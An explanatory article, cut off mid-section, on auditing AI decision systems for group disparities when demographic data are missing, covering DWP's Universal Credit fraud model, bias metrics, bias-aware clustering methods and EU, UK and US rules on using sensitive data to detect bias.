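# Detecting group disparities in AI outputs without demographic records: clustering-based audits and their limits

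## Measuring unequal outcomes when group membership is unknown

The direct way to check whether an AI system that makes decisions about people treats demographic groups unequally is to compare how often it rejects, flags or misjudges members of each group. This requires a record of who belongs to which group. Tomar writes in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) that most institutions that run such audits lack complete records because they never collected the data, people declined to provide them, or the records are inconsistent. A clustering-based audit uses the data that do exist. An algorithm sorts people into clusters with similar recorded features, an auditor looks for clusters with unusually bad outcomes, and someone then works out who is in them.

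The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) lacks most of the demographic data it would need to check one of its machine-learning models for unequal outcomes. The model screens for fraud when new claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, request an advance on their first payment. DWP's official record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a classifier that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. Staff approve or decline high-risk requests without knowing that the model flagged them. DWP's fairness assessment, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers the year to March 2025. British equality law protects nine characteristics, including race, religion, disability and sex, but DWP could measure disparities only for age, which it calculates from dates of birth. For the other eight it depends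 on optional equality questions, and too few flagged claimants answered them to reach the department's 70% threshold.

Referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic are still missing. When a member of Parliament asked for them in October 2026, the department's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none and stated that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The reply presumably included the word "directly" because the Advances model sends requests to staff for a check before payment. A month later the department was testing another model to help choose Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

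### Bias metrics

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as ethnicity, sex, religion or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. To compare groups that differ in a protected attribute, an auditor first picks a bias metric, which is a quantity recorded for each person, such as whether the system flagged them, refused their request or gave them a wrong answer. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, write the metric for person $i$ as $m_i = M(f(x_i), y_i)$. The person's recorded features are $x_i$, the system's decision is $f(x_i)$, and the true outcome, which only some metrics need, is $y_i$. The group gap is the difference in the average $m_i$ between two demographic groups.

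Three versions of it come up constantly. Let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that the system flagged a person, $Y=1$ that the person really committed fraud, and $A$ the person's group. Demographic parity asks for equal rates of a decision, so the gap is

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a).$$

The false positive rate is the share of honest people whom the system flags, and its gap is

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=b) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=a).$$

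Accuracy is the share of people about whom the system is right:

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=b) - P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=a).$$

An auditor can compute the demographic parity gap from decisions and group labels alone. The false positive gap and the accuracy gap also require the true outcomes. For more than two groups, Tomar subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest.

In the invented data below, a rule flags everyone who has lived at their current address for fewer than five months. The rule does not use the last column.

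| Claimant | Months at address | Flagged | Fraudulent | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | no | B |
| 2 | 2 | yes | yes | B |
| 3 | 3 | yes | no | B |
| 4 | 4 | yes | yes | A |
| 5 | 5 | no | no | B |
| 6 | 20 | no | no | A |
| 7 | 22 | no | no | B |
| 8 | 24 | no | no | A |
| 9 | 26 | no | yes | A |
| 10 | 28 | no | no | A |

The rule flags three of the five people in group B and one of the five in group A, a demographic parity gap of 40 percentage points. It flags two of the four honest people in group B and none of the three in group A, so the false positive rates differ by 50 points. It classifies three people correctly in group B and four in group A, an accuracy gap of 20 points.

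Metrics can disagree much more sharply than this in practice. DWP holds data on nationality, and its model flagged non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals. Once the model had flagged someone, staff refused the advance about equally often in both groups, with a ratio of 0.97 that is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Similar refusal rates after a flag can still leave more non-UK nationals going through an extra check before being approved. If the model flags 100 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals and half of those flags end in refusal, 50 approved claimants have gone through an extra check. The two ratios then imply 227 flags per 10,000 requests from non-UK nationals, of which about 110 end in refusal and 117 in approval. For claimants aged 55 to 65, both metrics show a disparity. The model flagged them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and the flags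 were right only 0.58 times as often.

True outcomes are also harder to obtain than decisions. DWP counts a flag as correct when a member of staff declines the advance, so any bias in staff decisions would carry over into the measurement. A false positive rate is even harder to measure, because it requires an estimate of how many honest people are among the unflagged, and an organisation normally has no reason to check them.

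### What remains without the labels

Without the last column of the table, the auditor can still compute the overall flag rate (40%), the overall accuracy (70%) and the same quantities for any subset that the remaining columns define, such as everyone who moved within the past year. If the fraud column is also missing, the auditor can compute only flag rates.

Without group labels, an auditor cannot calculate the parity gap, and the totals barely constrain it. Even if the auditor knew that each group had five members, all four flags might belong to either group, so the gap could be anywhere from 80 percentage points against A to 80 against B. Narrowing this range requires a link between the recorded features and the missing labels.

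### Why leaving an attribute out does not prevent disparities

Such links are common, and they allow a system to produce a gap between groups without receiving group membership as an input. The contrary belief, called fairness through unawareness, is that a model cannot discriminate by race if it does not receive race as an input. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125, calls this the folk theory of fair machine learning and tests it on ZIP codes that correlate with both race and the outcome. The rule in the table above is a simple counterexample. It uses only months at an address, but it flags group B three times as often as group A because more of B's members have moved recently.

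Months at an address is a proxy here, meaning a recorded feature or combination of features that correlates with a protected attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on proxies in lending, uses a distinction from earlier work between simple proxies, which are single features, and complex proxies, which are sets of features. Lenders often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. A list that grades variables one at a time can catch a simple proxy but will probably miss a complex one. For example, the phone someone uses, the hour they apply and the length of their credit history might each correlate weakly with age but together predict it well.

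The DWP model appears to be a current example. The IMA, a British body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into complaints about the model. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) reports an assurance that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. If that is right, the ratio of 2.27 arises from other claim characteristics that differ between UK and non-UK nationals.

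### Grouping people by what is on record

A clustering audit uses the same correlations that make fairness through unawareness fail. If most recent movers belong to group B, a cluster of recent movers is roughly a cluster of group B members.

The best-known clustering algorithm is k-means. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm begins with k provisional centres. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nobody changes cluster. For example, k-means can group the ten claimants by months at address alone, with k set to 2 and poorly chosen starting centres of 1 and 2 months. In the first round, claimant 1 is alone in one cluster and the other nine are in the second, which has an average of 14.9 months. Claimants 2 to 5 are now closer to 1 than to 14.9, so they switch. The averages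 become 3 and 24, nobody switches again, and the algorithm stops with claimants 1 to 5 in one cluster and 6 to 10 in the other.

With several features, the distance is the straight-line distance across all of them, so the user has to put them on comparable scales first, or a feature in pounds will dominate one in years. Categories such as type of education have no meaningful average, so for those Holstege and colleagues use k-modes, a related method that takes the most common value of each feature as the centre and counts mismatches as the distance. Their audit also uses the bias metric to guide the splitting, through an algorithm called hierarchical bias-aware clustering (HBAC).

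Text and images need a further step because a chat message, for example, has no columns to cluster on. An embedding is a function, $E: \mathcal{X} \to \mathbb{R}^d$, that turns an item into a fixed-length list of numbers. Developers usually train it so that similar items end up close together. A good text embedding places "My payment is late" near "I still haven't received the money", even though they share hardly any words. K-means can then cluster the lists of numbers.

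Removing protected attributes before making an embedding does not reliably remove their traces. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, withheld attributes such as age and income from survey and census data and fitted self-organizing maps, which are grids of prototype points that follow the shape of the data. One coordinate of the resulting embedding still correlated with a withheld attribute at up to 0.85. They also worked out what such a correlation implies. If a share $p$ of people have some yes-or-no attribute, and a coordinate with standard deviation $\sigma$ has correlation $r$ with it, then the average positions of the two groups on that coordinate differ by

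$$\frac{|r|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

For two groups of equal size and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to 1.6 standard deviations, which is enough for a clustering algorithm to largely separate the groups without labels. However, five more common methods that Bingham and colleagues ran on the same data reached correlations of at most 0.44. An auditor who picks a different embedding may therefore find only a weak sign of a group, or none, and a clustering that does not separate a group cannot show how the system treats it.

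### From a cluster to a group

The auditor can now compute the cluster gap, which is the difference in the average bias metric between one cluster and everyone else, or between two clusters. In the example, the rule flags four of the five recent movers and none of the others, so the cluster gap is 80 percentage points. The group gap was 40. The audit gets the direction of the disparity right but doubles its size, and the auditor could not have detected this error from the unlabelled data. The two gaps differ because the cluster does not match group B exactly. Claimant 4 belongs to group A but is in the badly treated cluster, and claimant 7 belongs to group B but is outside it.

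A human auditor then has to decide whether the worst-treated cluster (people who moved recently) corresponds to a group that deserves protection. Recent movers might be students, migrants, people who have left a violent partner, or a mixture with nothing else in common. Official statistics and caseworkers' knowledge can help the auditor determine which. The cluster serves as a proxy for the group, and Wang, Yin and colleagues warn in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) that if a proxy correlates weakly or wrongly with the real attribute, the estimate of bias may be too low or too high.

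People disagree about using a stand-in for group membership even when it is a single well-understood feature. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* treats the disparities by nationality, relationship status and reported illness as more worrying because those characteristics serve as proxies for ethnicity, marital status and disability. DWP rejects this use of proxies and says its nationality figures support no conclusion about any protected characteristic. Nationality and ethnicity plainly overlap, so the figures are a reason to look further, but they don't give the size of an ethnic disparity. A cluster of recent movers would be even weaker evidence.

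### Disparity and discrimination

Confirming a gap between groups would not settle whether a practice is illegal. Under European law, a neutral-looking practice is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Holstege and colleagues cite a 2012 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that Spanish pension rules disadvantaging part-time workers discriminated indirectly against women. Part-time work was a proxy for sex because more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women. A clustering algorithm cannot judge whether a practice is justified, and the researchers state that their tool cannot establish prohibited discrimination on its own. They offer its output as a starting point for human experts.

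DWP's response to its own figures shows how much the defence can permit. The department calls a disparity notable when the ratio between two groups falls outside the range 0.80 to 1.25. The ratio of 2.27 is far outside that range, but the department still judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep the model running. Its reasons were that a human makes every decision, that a flag delays a legitimate payment by a median of one day, and that the model finds fraud about three times as effectively as random selection. It also promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. The IMA closed its inquiry with no further action, partly because of classified information from the department that outsiders cannot check.

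## What the law allows an auditor to know about people

In the EU, data protection law is one reason organisations often lack group labels. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories cover information about a person's race or ethnicity, health, genetics, politics, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, and sex life or sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. Processing includes collecting and analysing, so the ban applies even if an auditor quickly deletes the data.

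The Article 9 list only partly matches the attributes protected by equality law. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, counts six grounds on which EU directives forbid discrimination. Disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation also fall under Article 9, but age and gender do not. The lists differ because equality law restricts the grounds on which people make decisions, while Article 9 restricts information that could put someone at serious risk if misused, such as a register of people by ethnicity or religion. Lawmakers presumably saw less danger in age and gender, which appear in most ordinary paperwork. An auditor in the EU can therefore usually compare outcomes for men and women under the GDPR's general rules, but needs an exception to Article 9 to compare ethnic groups.

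The most obvious exception is explicit consent. Consent has to be free, and someone asking for a job or a benefit may not feel able to refuse, so van Bekkum thinks organisations often cannot obtain valid consent. Relying on consent also produces patchy data, as DWP found with its optional equality questions. Another exception, Article 9(2)(g), allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest if an EU or national law provides for it with suitable safeguards. Van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that did so for removing bias from AI. *Fairness versus Privacy* (Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet, 2024) points to exceptions for scientific research, which would probably help a university study more than a company's routine audit.

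### The AI Act's exception and its six conditions

The EU's AI Act of 2024 supplied the missing law. Its Article 10(5) let the provider of a high-risk AI system process special categories of data as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, essential services and policing. The provider had to meet all of these conditions, which a 2026 amendment has since moved to another article but not relaxed:

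- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones, and van Bekkum points out that making representative ones may itself require a sample of real sensitive data.
- (b) The organisation limits reuse by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
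- (c) It controls and documents access, and admits only authorised people who have a duty of confidentiality.
- (d) It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
- (e) It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- (f) Its records explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have sufficed.

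Condition (d) complicates independent audits because it doesn't expressly allow for an outside auditor. Van Bekkum thinks it rules out data-sharing platforms but still lets a provider receive anonymised data from a body that collected them lawfully, such as a national statistics office. An auditor might also run the analysis inside the organisation's own systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes a recital of the Act that favours technology like this, which brings algorithms to the data without copying the data. Condition (e) makes it hard to check later whether a disparity has returned, because the organisation would have to collect the data again.

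The original exception also left out many organisations. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that the dating app Breeze was both allowed and required to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. As van Bekkum notes, dating apps are not high-risk systems, so Breeze could not have used Article 10(5) to find out which users the algorithm disadvantaged.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

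*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It deleted Article 10(5) and moved the exception to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems can still use the exception, and the new article extends it to deployers of those systems (the organisations that use them) and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Breeze would now qualify if it met the six conditions, as would a company that runs a chatbot. The extension does not require anyone to look for bias.

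Article 4a may give providers of high-risk systems less room to check for bias than it gives everyone else. The part for these providers still refers to their duty to examine training, validation and testing data, while the part for everyone else has no such reference. Van Bekkum read the same reference in the old text as excluding biases that arise in the model itself or in its use. If Van Bekkum's reading still holds, an employer could use ethnicity data to check whom a hiring system rejects, but the company that built the system could use it only to check the training, validation and testing data.

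In practice, organisations have been able to use Article 4a since July 2026, because it was added to a chapter of the AI Act that had applied since 2 February 2025. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. As of December 2026, the AI Act therefore permits many organisations to use sensitive data to look for bias but does not yet require any of them to do so.

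An organisation that uses the exception to Article 9 of the GDPR also needs an ordinary lawful basis under Article 6. Van Bekkum considered a legal obligation the most plausible basis, namely the duty to examine high-risk datasets. That duty does not apply yet, and the organisations that gained the exception in 2026 have no such duty. A private company would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests instead. People can object to processing on that basis, and van Bekkum warns that if too many do, the remaining data may no longer be representative.

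Simple algorithms may fall outside the exception. Under the AI Act's definition, an AI system must be able to infer outputs from inputs. Van Bekkum thinks this excludes traditional rule-based software in principle, although context can matter. The Dutch student finance algorithm that Holstege and colleagues audited was a rule-based score built on three characteristics. An agency using a similar algorithm today might be unable to invoke Article 4a, even if the algorithm caused serious harm.

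### Whether clustering makes sensitive data unnecessary

A clustering audit that could reliably find ethnic disparities would weaken the legal case for collecting data on ethnicity. The EU's Court of Justice treats a measure as necessary only if no less intrusive one would achieve the same aim. In *Schecke* (2010), it struck down rules on publishing the names of individual farm subsidy recipients because lawmakers could have chosen a less intrusive measure that still contributed effectively to their aim. Van Bekkum applies the same test to the AI Act and lists unsupervised learning, the family of methods that includes clustering, among the techniques that need less sensitive data.

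The word "effectively" in condition (a) probably preserves most of the exception. Van Bekkum argues that an audit without sensitive data might show that a system disadvantages migrants in general, but that finding an effect on a specific ethnic group still requires ethnicity data. Among the invented claimants in the previous section, the gap between clusters was twice the gap between groups, so an auditor who needed the size of the group gap would have had no adequate substitute for the group labels.

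An organisation that collects demographic labels still risks being found in breach of the law if someone later shows that it didn't need them. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which academics publish a paper proving that census and archive data would have been enough to correct a government recruitment system, so the system had broken the law by collecting sensitive data unnecessarily. Someone could make the same argument about clustering, but proving it would be circular, because the only direct way to know whether the clusters would have exposed an ethnic disparity is to compare them with data on ethnicity.

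Van Bekkum leaves the question of how strictly courts will apply the test to future cases. Until then, the cautious course is to run the clustering first and record which questions it does not answer. The organisation can then collect ethnicity data for a sample just large enough to answer them. These steps would also produce most of the explanation that condition (f) requires.

### Whether a cluster can itself be sensitive data

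A second legal problem is that clustering results might fall under Article 9 even if nobody asked about ethnicity. The article, reproduced in *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), covers "personal data revealing racial or ethnic origin", and data can reveal a person's origin without explicitly recording it.

The Court of Justice has read the article broadly. In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian case, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner can amount to processing data on sexual orientation, because readers can deduce the official's orientation from the name. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), on Facebook's collection of data about visits to other websites, it added that the ban applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company was looking for it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it classed customers' details from online orders for non-prescription medicines that only pharmacies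 may sell as health data, even though the medicine is probably, but not certainly, for the buyer.

Suppose an auditor finds a large cluster of recent movers and learns that 80% of them belong to one ethnic group. That percentage isn't personal data if nobody can link it to an individual, but a file that records which cluster each named person belongs to is. Anyone who has both can infer a person's probable ethnicity, and after *Lindenapotheke* a probable inference may be enough to make the data special-category data under the GDPR.

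There is a reasonable argument on the other side, because in all three cases the inference started from something specific to the individual, such as a partner's name or a purchase. If a statistical correlation alone were enough, a postcode would be special-category data in any segregated city, and Article 9 would cover most ordinary records. Courts will presumably not go that far, but it's hard to predict where they will draw the line. The risk seems greatest when a cluster consists almost entirely of one group and the auditor writes the group's name next to each member. An auditor can reduce this risk by describing clusters only in aggregate and storing the descriptions apart from the individual assignments. Deliberately estimating each person's ethnicity, for example from a surname, is much more likely to need an exception such as Article 4a.

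EU lawmakers may still amend the GDPR itself through a separate Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

### Britain and the United States

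Britain kept the GDPR's special categories after it left the EU, but it has a broader exception for equality monitoring. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to keep equality of treatment under review. They may not use the data for decisions about a particular person, and must stop processing a person's data if that person objects in writing. DWP's problem is therefore mainly that too few people answer its questions. Van Bekkum cites government guidance from June 2023, *Improving Responsible Access to Demographic Data to Address Bias*, for ways to obtain such data, including asking people directly, running data donation campaigns and inferring attributes from proxies. In its guidance on inferences, the British data protection regulator has considered how certain they are and whether the organisation draws them deliberately,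 whereas the EU court treated intention as irrelevant in *Meta Platforms*.

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 9, and New York City even requires comparisons by group. Since 2023, as Holstege and colleagues mention, automated hiring tools there have needed an audit by an independent third party. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic category, and divides each rate by the highest one. The calculation excludes applicants whose category is unknown, and the employer publishes their number. City guidance does not let auditors use inferred demographics, so clustering cannot substitute for the missing answers. If half the applicants decline to state their race, the published ratios by race describe only the other half, who may have fared differently.

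The US federal government has turned against disparate impact, the legal theory behind such comparisons, which roughly corresponds to indirect discrimination in Europe. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and that December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue an employer over it, and states and cities have laws of their own.

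### The argument over collecting more

The argument for a wider right to collect sensitive data is that testing for discrimination is difficult without them. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023), in *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence*, argued before the AI Act that a new exception would let organisations test for discrimination and would fit the idea of designing systems to be non-discriminatory from the start. Van Bekkum later suggested that developers might have prevented many past AI scandals with the necessary data. Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet call sensitive data essential for research into fair AI and say that more private ways of using them are understudied.

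Zuiderveen Borgesius and van Bekkum also set out the objections in *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Merely storing sensitive data threatens privacy and can lead to stigmatisation, and organisations could abuse an exception to gather data they want for other reasons. They add that methods for building non-discriminatory AI are immature, so an organisation might collect everyone's ethnicity and still fail to fix its system.

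Others worry about who decides when collection is necessary. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that if AI providers are left to interpret the rules, they may apply them inconsistently and in their own interest, at the expense of data protection. Europe's data protection authorities took a similar position in January 2026, when the Omnibus was still a proposal. Mondaq reports that they supported its practical aims as long as it did not lower the protection of fundamental rights. According to the National Law Review, they wanted processing for bias detection to stay strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope. The final text keeps "strictly necessary" for every organisation it covers, but far more organisations can now use the exception, and under condition (f) each writes its own justification.

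DWP's nationality figures partly support both sides. Having the data did not by itself remove the disparity, since the department kept the model running. But without the data, neither the department nor its critics would have known how large the disparity was, and the department would have had less reason to promise changes.

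## How bias-aware clustering divides people into groups

Hierarchical bias-aware clustering (HBAC) began as a way to find users whom a recommendation system serves badly. Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya (2021), in *Bias-Aware Hierarchical Clustering for detecting the discriminated groups of users*, argued that developers often tune recommenders to mainstream tastes and so neglect minorities with other preferences. Because an operator may not know in advance who those people are, the algorithm clustered users by the recommender's own embeddings and looked for clusters that the recommender served poorly. A separate explanatory model then described who was in them. On one synthetic and two real datasets, HBAC found more severe disparities than other clustering methods did. Dos Santos and Comarela (2025), in *Group Fairness in Recommendation Systems*, used hierarchical clustering to look for hidden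 groups among people who rate films and books.

Selma Muhammad adapted the method for the City of Amsterdam, which wanted to check its algorithms without naming the vulnerable groups beforehand. Muhammad ran HBAC with three different clustering algorithms on two synthetic datasets and two real ones, including COMPAS, a US dataset for predicting reoffending. K-means found the largest gap in three of the four datasets. DBSCAN, which forms clusters where data points are close together, was good at finding small pockets of errors that Muhammad had planted inside larger clusters. One badly treated cluster contained more African-American people than the rest of the data. But ethnicity was a recorded feature in that dataset, so the result doesn't show that HBAC would have found the group without it.

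The size of the largest gap is also a doubtful way to rank methods, especially in the Amsterdam version, where Muhammad added the system's error on each person to the data as an extra feature. If that feature's scale is large enough, k-means puts everyone the system misjudged into one cluster and everyone else into the other. The gap is then 100 percentage points, though the misjudged people may have nothing else in common. Muhammad adjusted the scale to avoid this, but even a moderate weight on errors will tend to inflate the gap. Checking the gap on new people would not remove the problem, because their errors would help decide which cluster they join.

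### The steps

The version that Holstege and colleagues used for their Dutch audit clusters people by their features alone. It needs a table of features, each person's value on the bias metric (with higher values meaning worse treatment), a maximum number of iterations and a minimum cluster size. It then works as follows:

1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, choose the one whose bias metric has the highest standard deviation.
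3. Split it in two with k-means or k-modes.
4. Accept the split if both halves reach the minimum size and the worse half has an average bias metric at least as high as the cluster had before. Otherwise, keep the cluster whole.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop at the maximum number of iterations or when no untried cluster remains.

The algorithm tries to split each cluster only once, so outliers can stop it early. Suppose the minimum cluster size is 100 and k-means first splits 1,000 people into 30 outliers and 970 others. The algorithm rejects the split because 30 is too few. It has no other cluster to try, so it leaves everyone in a single cluster, even if a different split would have exposed a large gap.

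### A worked example

Suppose a system treats 20% of 1,000 people adversely, for example by flagging them. The bias metric is 1 for those people and 0 for the others, so a cluster's average is its adverse rate. K-means divides everyone into clusters A and B, and then divides B into B1 and B2.

| Cluster | People | Adverse rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 20% | 0.40 |
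| A | 600 | 10% | 0.30 |
| B | 400 | 35% | 0.48 |
| B1 (part of B) | 250 | 20% | 0.40 |
| B2 (part of B) | 150 | 60% | 0.49 |

After the first split, the algorithm selects B because its standard deviation is higher than A's. With a minimum cluster size of 100, it accepts the division into B1 and B2. It cannot split B2 further, because 150 people cannot form two clusters of 100. The result is a cluster of 150 people at 60%, compared with about 13% for everyone else, a gap of 47 points.

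With a minimum size of 200, the algorithm does not split B because B2 would be too small. The worst cluster is now B, with an adverse rate of 35% against 10% for A, a gap of 25 points. The 150 badly treated people are hidden among 250 others whose adverse rate is no higher than that of the whole population.

A fair test of the gaps uses people whose data did not help form the clusters, so an auditor also has to assign new people to clusters. Holstege and colleagues put each new person in the cluster with the nearest centroid, which is the average of its members. This can put a new person in a different cluster from an identical person in the original data. Suppose the only feature is months at an address, and clusters A and B have averages of 10 and 30. The border between them is at 20 months, so someone in the original data with 18 months goes into A. B then splits into B1, with an average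 of 24, and B2, with an average of 40, while the original person stays in A. The border between A and B1 is at 17 months, so a new person with 18 months goes into B1.

### How far the bias metric steers the splitting

For a yes/no metric, the standard deviation depends only on the adverse rate $p$:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The standard deviation peaks at 0.5 when the rate is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The algorithm therefore selects clusters with rates near 50% first, whether or not they conceal a badly treated group. A cluster at 90% has the same priority as one at 10%. Cluster A, for example, might consist of 540 people whom the system never flagged and 60 whom it always flagged. Its standard deviation would still be only 0.30, so HBAC would select B, B2 and B1 before it, and with a limit of four iterations it would never reach A.

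With a high limit, the order stops mattering, because the algorithm eventually tries every cluster. The bias metric could then still affect the result through the acceptance rule, but the rule as Holstege and colleagues print it can never reject a split on grounds of bias. Let a cluster $C$ with $n$ members split into $C'$ with $n'$ members and $C''$ with $n''$ members. The averages satisfy

$$\bar M(C) = \frac{n'}{n}\,\bar M(C') + \frac{n''}{n}\,\bar M(C'').$$

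The original cluster's average is a weighted average of its two parts' averages, so the worse part is always at least as bad as the original cluster, and only the minimum size can block a split. In the example, B's 35% must lie between B1's 20% and B2's 60%.

With a high iteration limit and fixed starting centres, HBAC as printed produces clusters that don't depend directly on the bias metric. In effect, it repeatedly splits people by similarity and then compares their outcomes. Holstege and colleagues allowed 1,000 iterations so that the splitting would continue until the minimum cluster size stopped it. In their audit, the metric could therefore influence the clusters only through the choice of that minimum. Clusters formed without regard to outcomes are less likely to produce a large gap by chance, but the algorithm also does not actively search for badly treated people.

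The acceptance rule would be a real test if it compared cluster gaps instead of averages. The gap between cluster B and everyone else is 25 points. If k-means split B into two clusters of 200, both at 35%, each new cluster's gap would be 18.75 points, because "everyone else" would now include the other 200 people. If the rule required at least one new cluster to match the original 25-point gap, it would reject this split. It would accept a split into two clusters of 200 only if one had an adverse rate of at least 40%.

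Some implementations calculate gaps. The City of Amsterdam defined a cluster's bias as the system's performance on that cluster minus its performance on the remaining clusters. Algorithm Audit's *Detecting higher-dimensional forms of proxy bias*, the documentation for the open-source package that accompanies the Dutch audit, also reports scores as differences between a cluster and everyone else. The documentation does not give the acceptance condition, so an auditor should check the source code to see whether the installed version compares gaps or averages.

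Another way to use the bias metric is to include it in the clustering objective. *LOGAN* (2020) describes a method that looks for coherent clusters in which performance differs greatly between known groups, such as men and women. It can reveal a local disparity that an overall average hides, but it requires group labels, which an auditor here doesn't have.

### Features, scaling and encoding

Clusters depend on which features the auditor includes and how much each one counts towards the distance between people. An invented example has four claimants and a system that flags everyone aged 60 or over.

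| Claimant | Age | Annual income | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | £20,000 | no |
| Q | 60 | £21,000 | yes |
| R | 22 | £40,000 | no |
| S | 62 | £41,000 | yes |

If the table records income in pounds, differences in income outweigh differences in age, and the best division for k-means puts P and Q in one cluster and R and S in the other. The system flags half of each cluster, so the cluster gap is zero. If the table records income in thousands of pounds, differences in age outweigh differences in income. The best division then puts P and R in one cluster and Q and S in the other, and the gap is 100 points. Leaving age out would return the gap to zero.

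Auditors usually standardise numerical features by dividing each one by its standard deviation. This removes the effect of units but doesn't determine which features should get more weight. In this example, the two divisions fit the data equally well after standardisation, so the starting centres determine which one k-means finds. If the auditor also included each person's year of birth, age would in effect count twice, and the division by age would fit better.

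Clustering categorical data with k-modes loses any order among the categories, because k-modes treats all mismatches as equally large. If age is recorded in bands, a student aged 15–18 is as far from one aged 19–20 as from one aged 25–50. Holstege and colleagues accepted this loss for age and distance to the parental home.

Holstege and colleagues also turned each category into a separate yes/no column, which gave them 17 columns for three characteristics. With this encoding, a k-modes centre has a "yes" for a category only if more than half of the cluster belongs to it. Suppose the most common distance is under 1 km in one cluster and over 50 km in another, but each accounts for only 40% of its cluster. Both centres then have "no" in every distance column, so distance doesn't affect which of the two clusters a student joins. If distance were a single column with eight possible values, the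 centres would be "under 1 km" and "over 50 km", and distance would affect the assignment. The yes/no encoding therefore tends to reduce the influence of characteristics with many categories.

*PEBAM* (Wilms, Sileno and Haned) uses k-medoids, in which the centre of each cluster is a real person from the data, to cluster data that mix numbers and categories. The method also repeatedly splits clusters in two, but it uses the features to decide when to stop. It stops splitting a cluster once every feature either barely varies within it or varies too much to help describe its members, or once the cluster falls below a set size. The clusters are easier to describe because nearly all the members of each one share some features.

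Wilms and colleagues also measured how much the starting centres affect the result. They ran their method 100 times on records of 1,000 German loan applicants, with different random starts, and got 47 different sets of clusters, the most frequent of which appeared 23 times. Simpler forms of k-medoids clustering also gave at least 15 different results in each configuration. These counts exaggerate the instability somewhat, since two results count as different even if only one person has changed cluster. Still, an auditor who runs a randomly started algorithm once cannot know whether another run would have found the same badly treated cluster.

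One remedy is to repeat the analysis under many settings. Parie, Voogt and Persson did this for a disinformation classifier in *An expert-led, deliberative audit informed by a quantitative bias scan*, using 162 configurations to produce more than 1,000 clustering results. The combined results agreed with the main analysis, which found that the classifier marked true content as false more often for a cluster of users with verified profiles, more followers and higher engagement. These users are not an obvious group for discrimination law to protect. An independent commission judged the risk of proxy discrimination low and thought the difference could be justified under certain conditions.

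### Choosing the minimum size

Holstege and colleagues choose the minimum size with the Calinski–Harabasz index, which compares variation between clusters with variation inside them. For $N$ people in $K$ clusters, the index is

$$CH = \frac{B/(K-1)}{W/(N-K)}.$$

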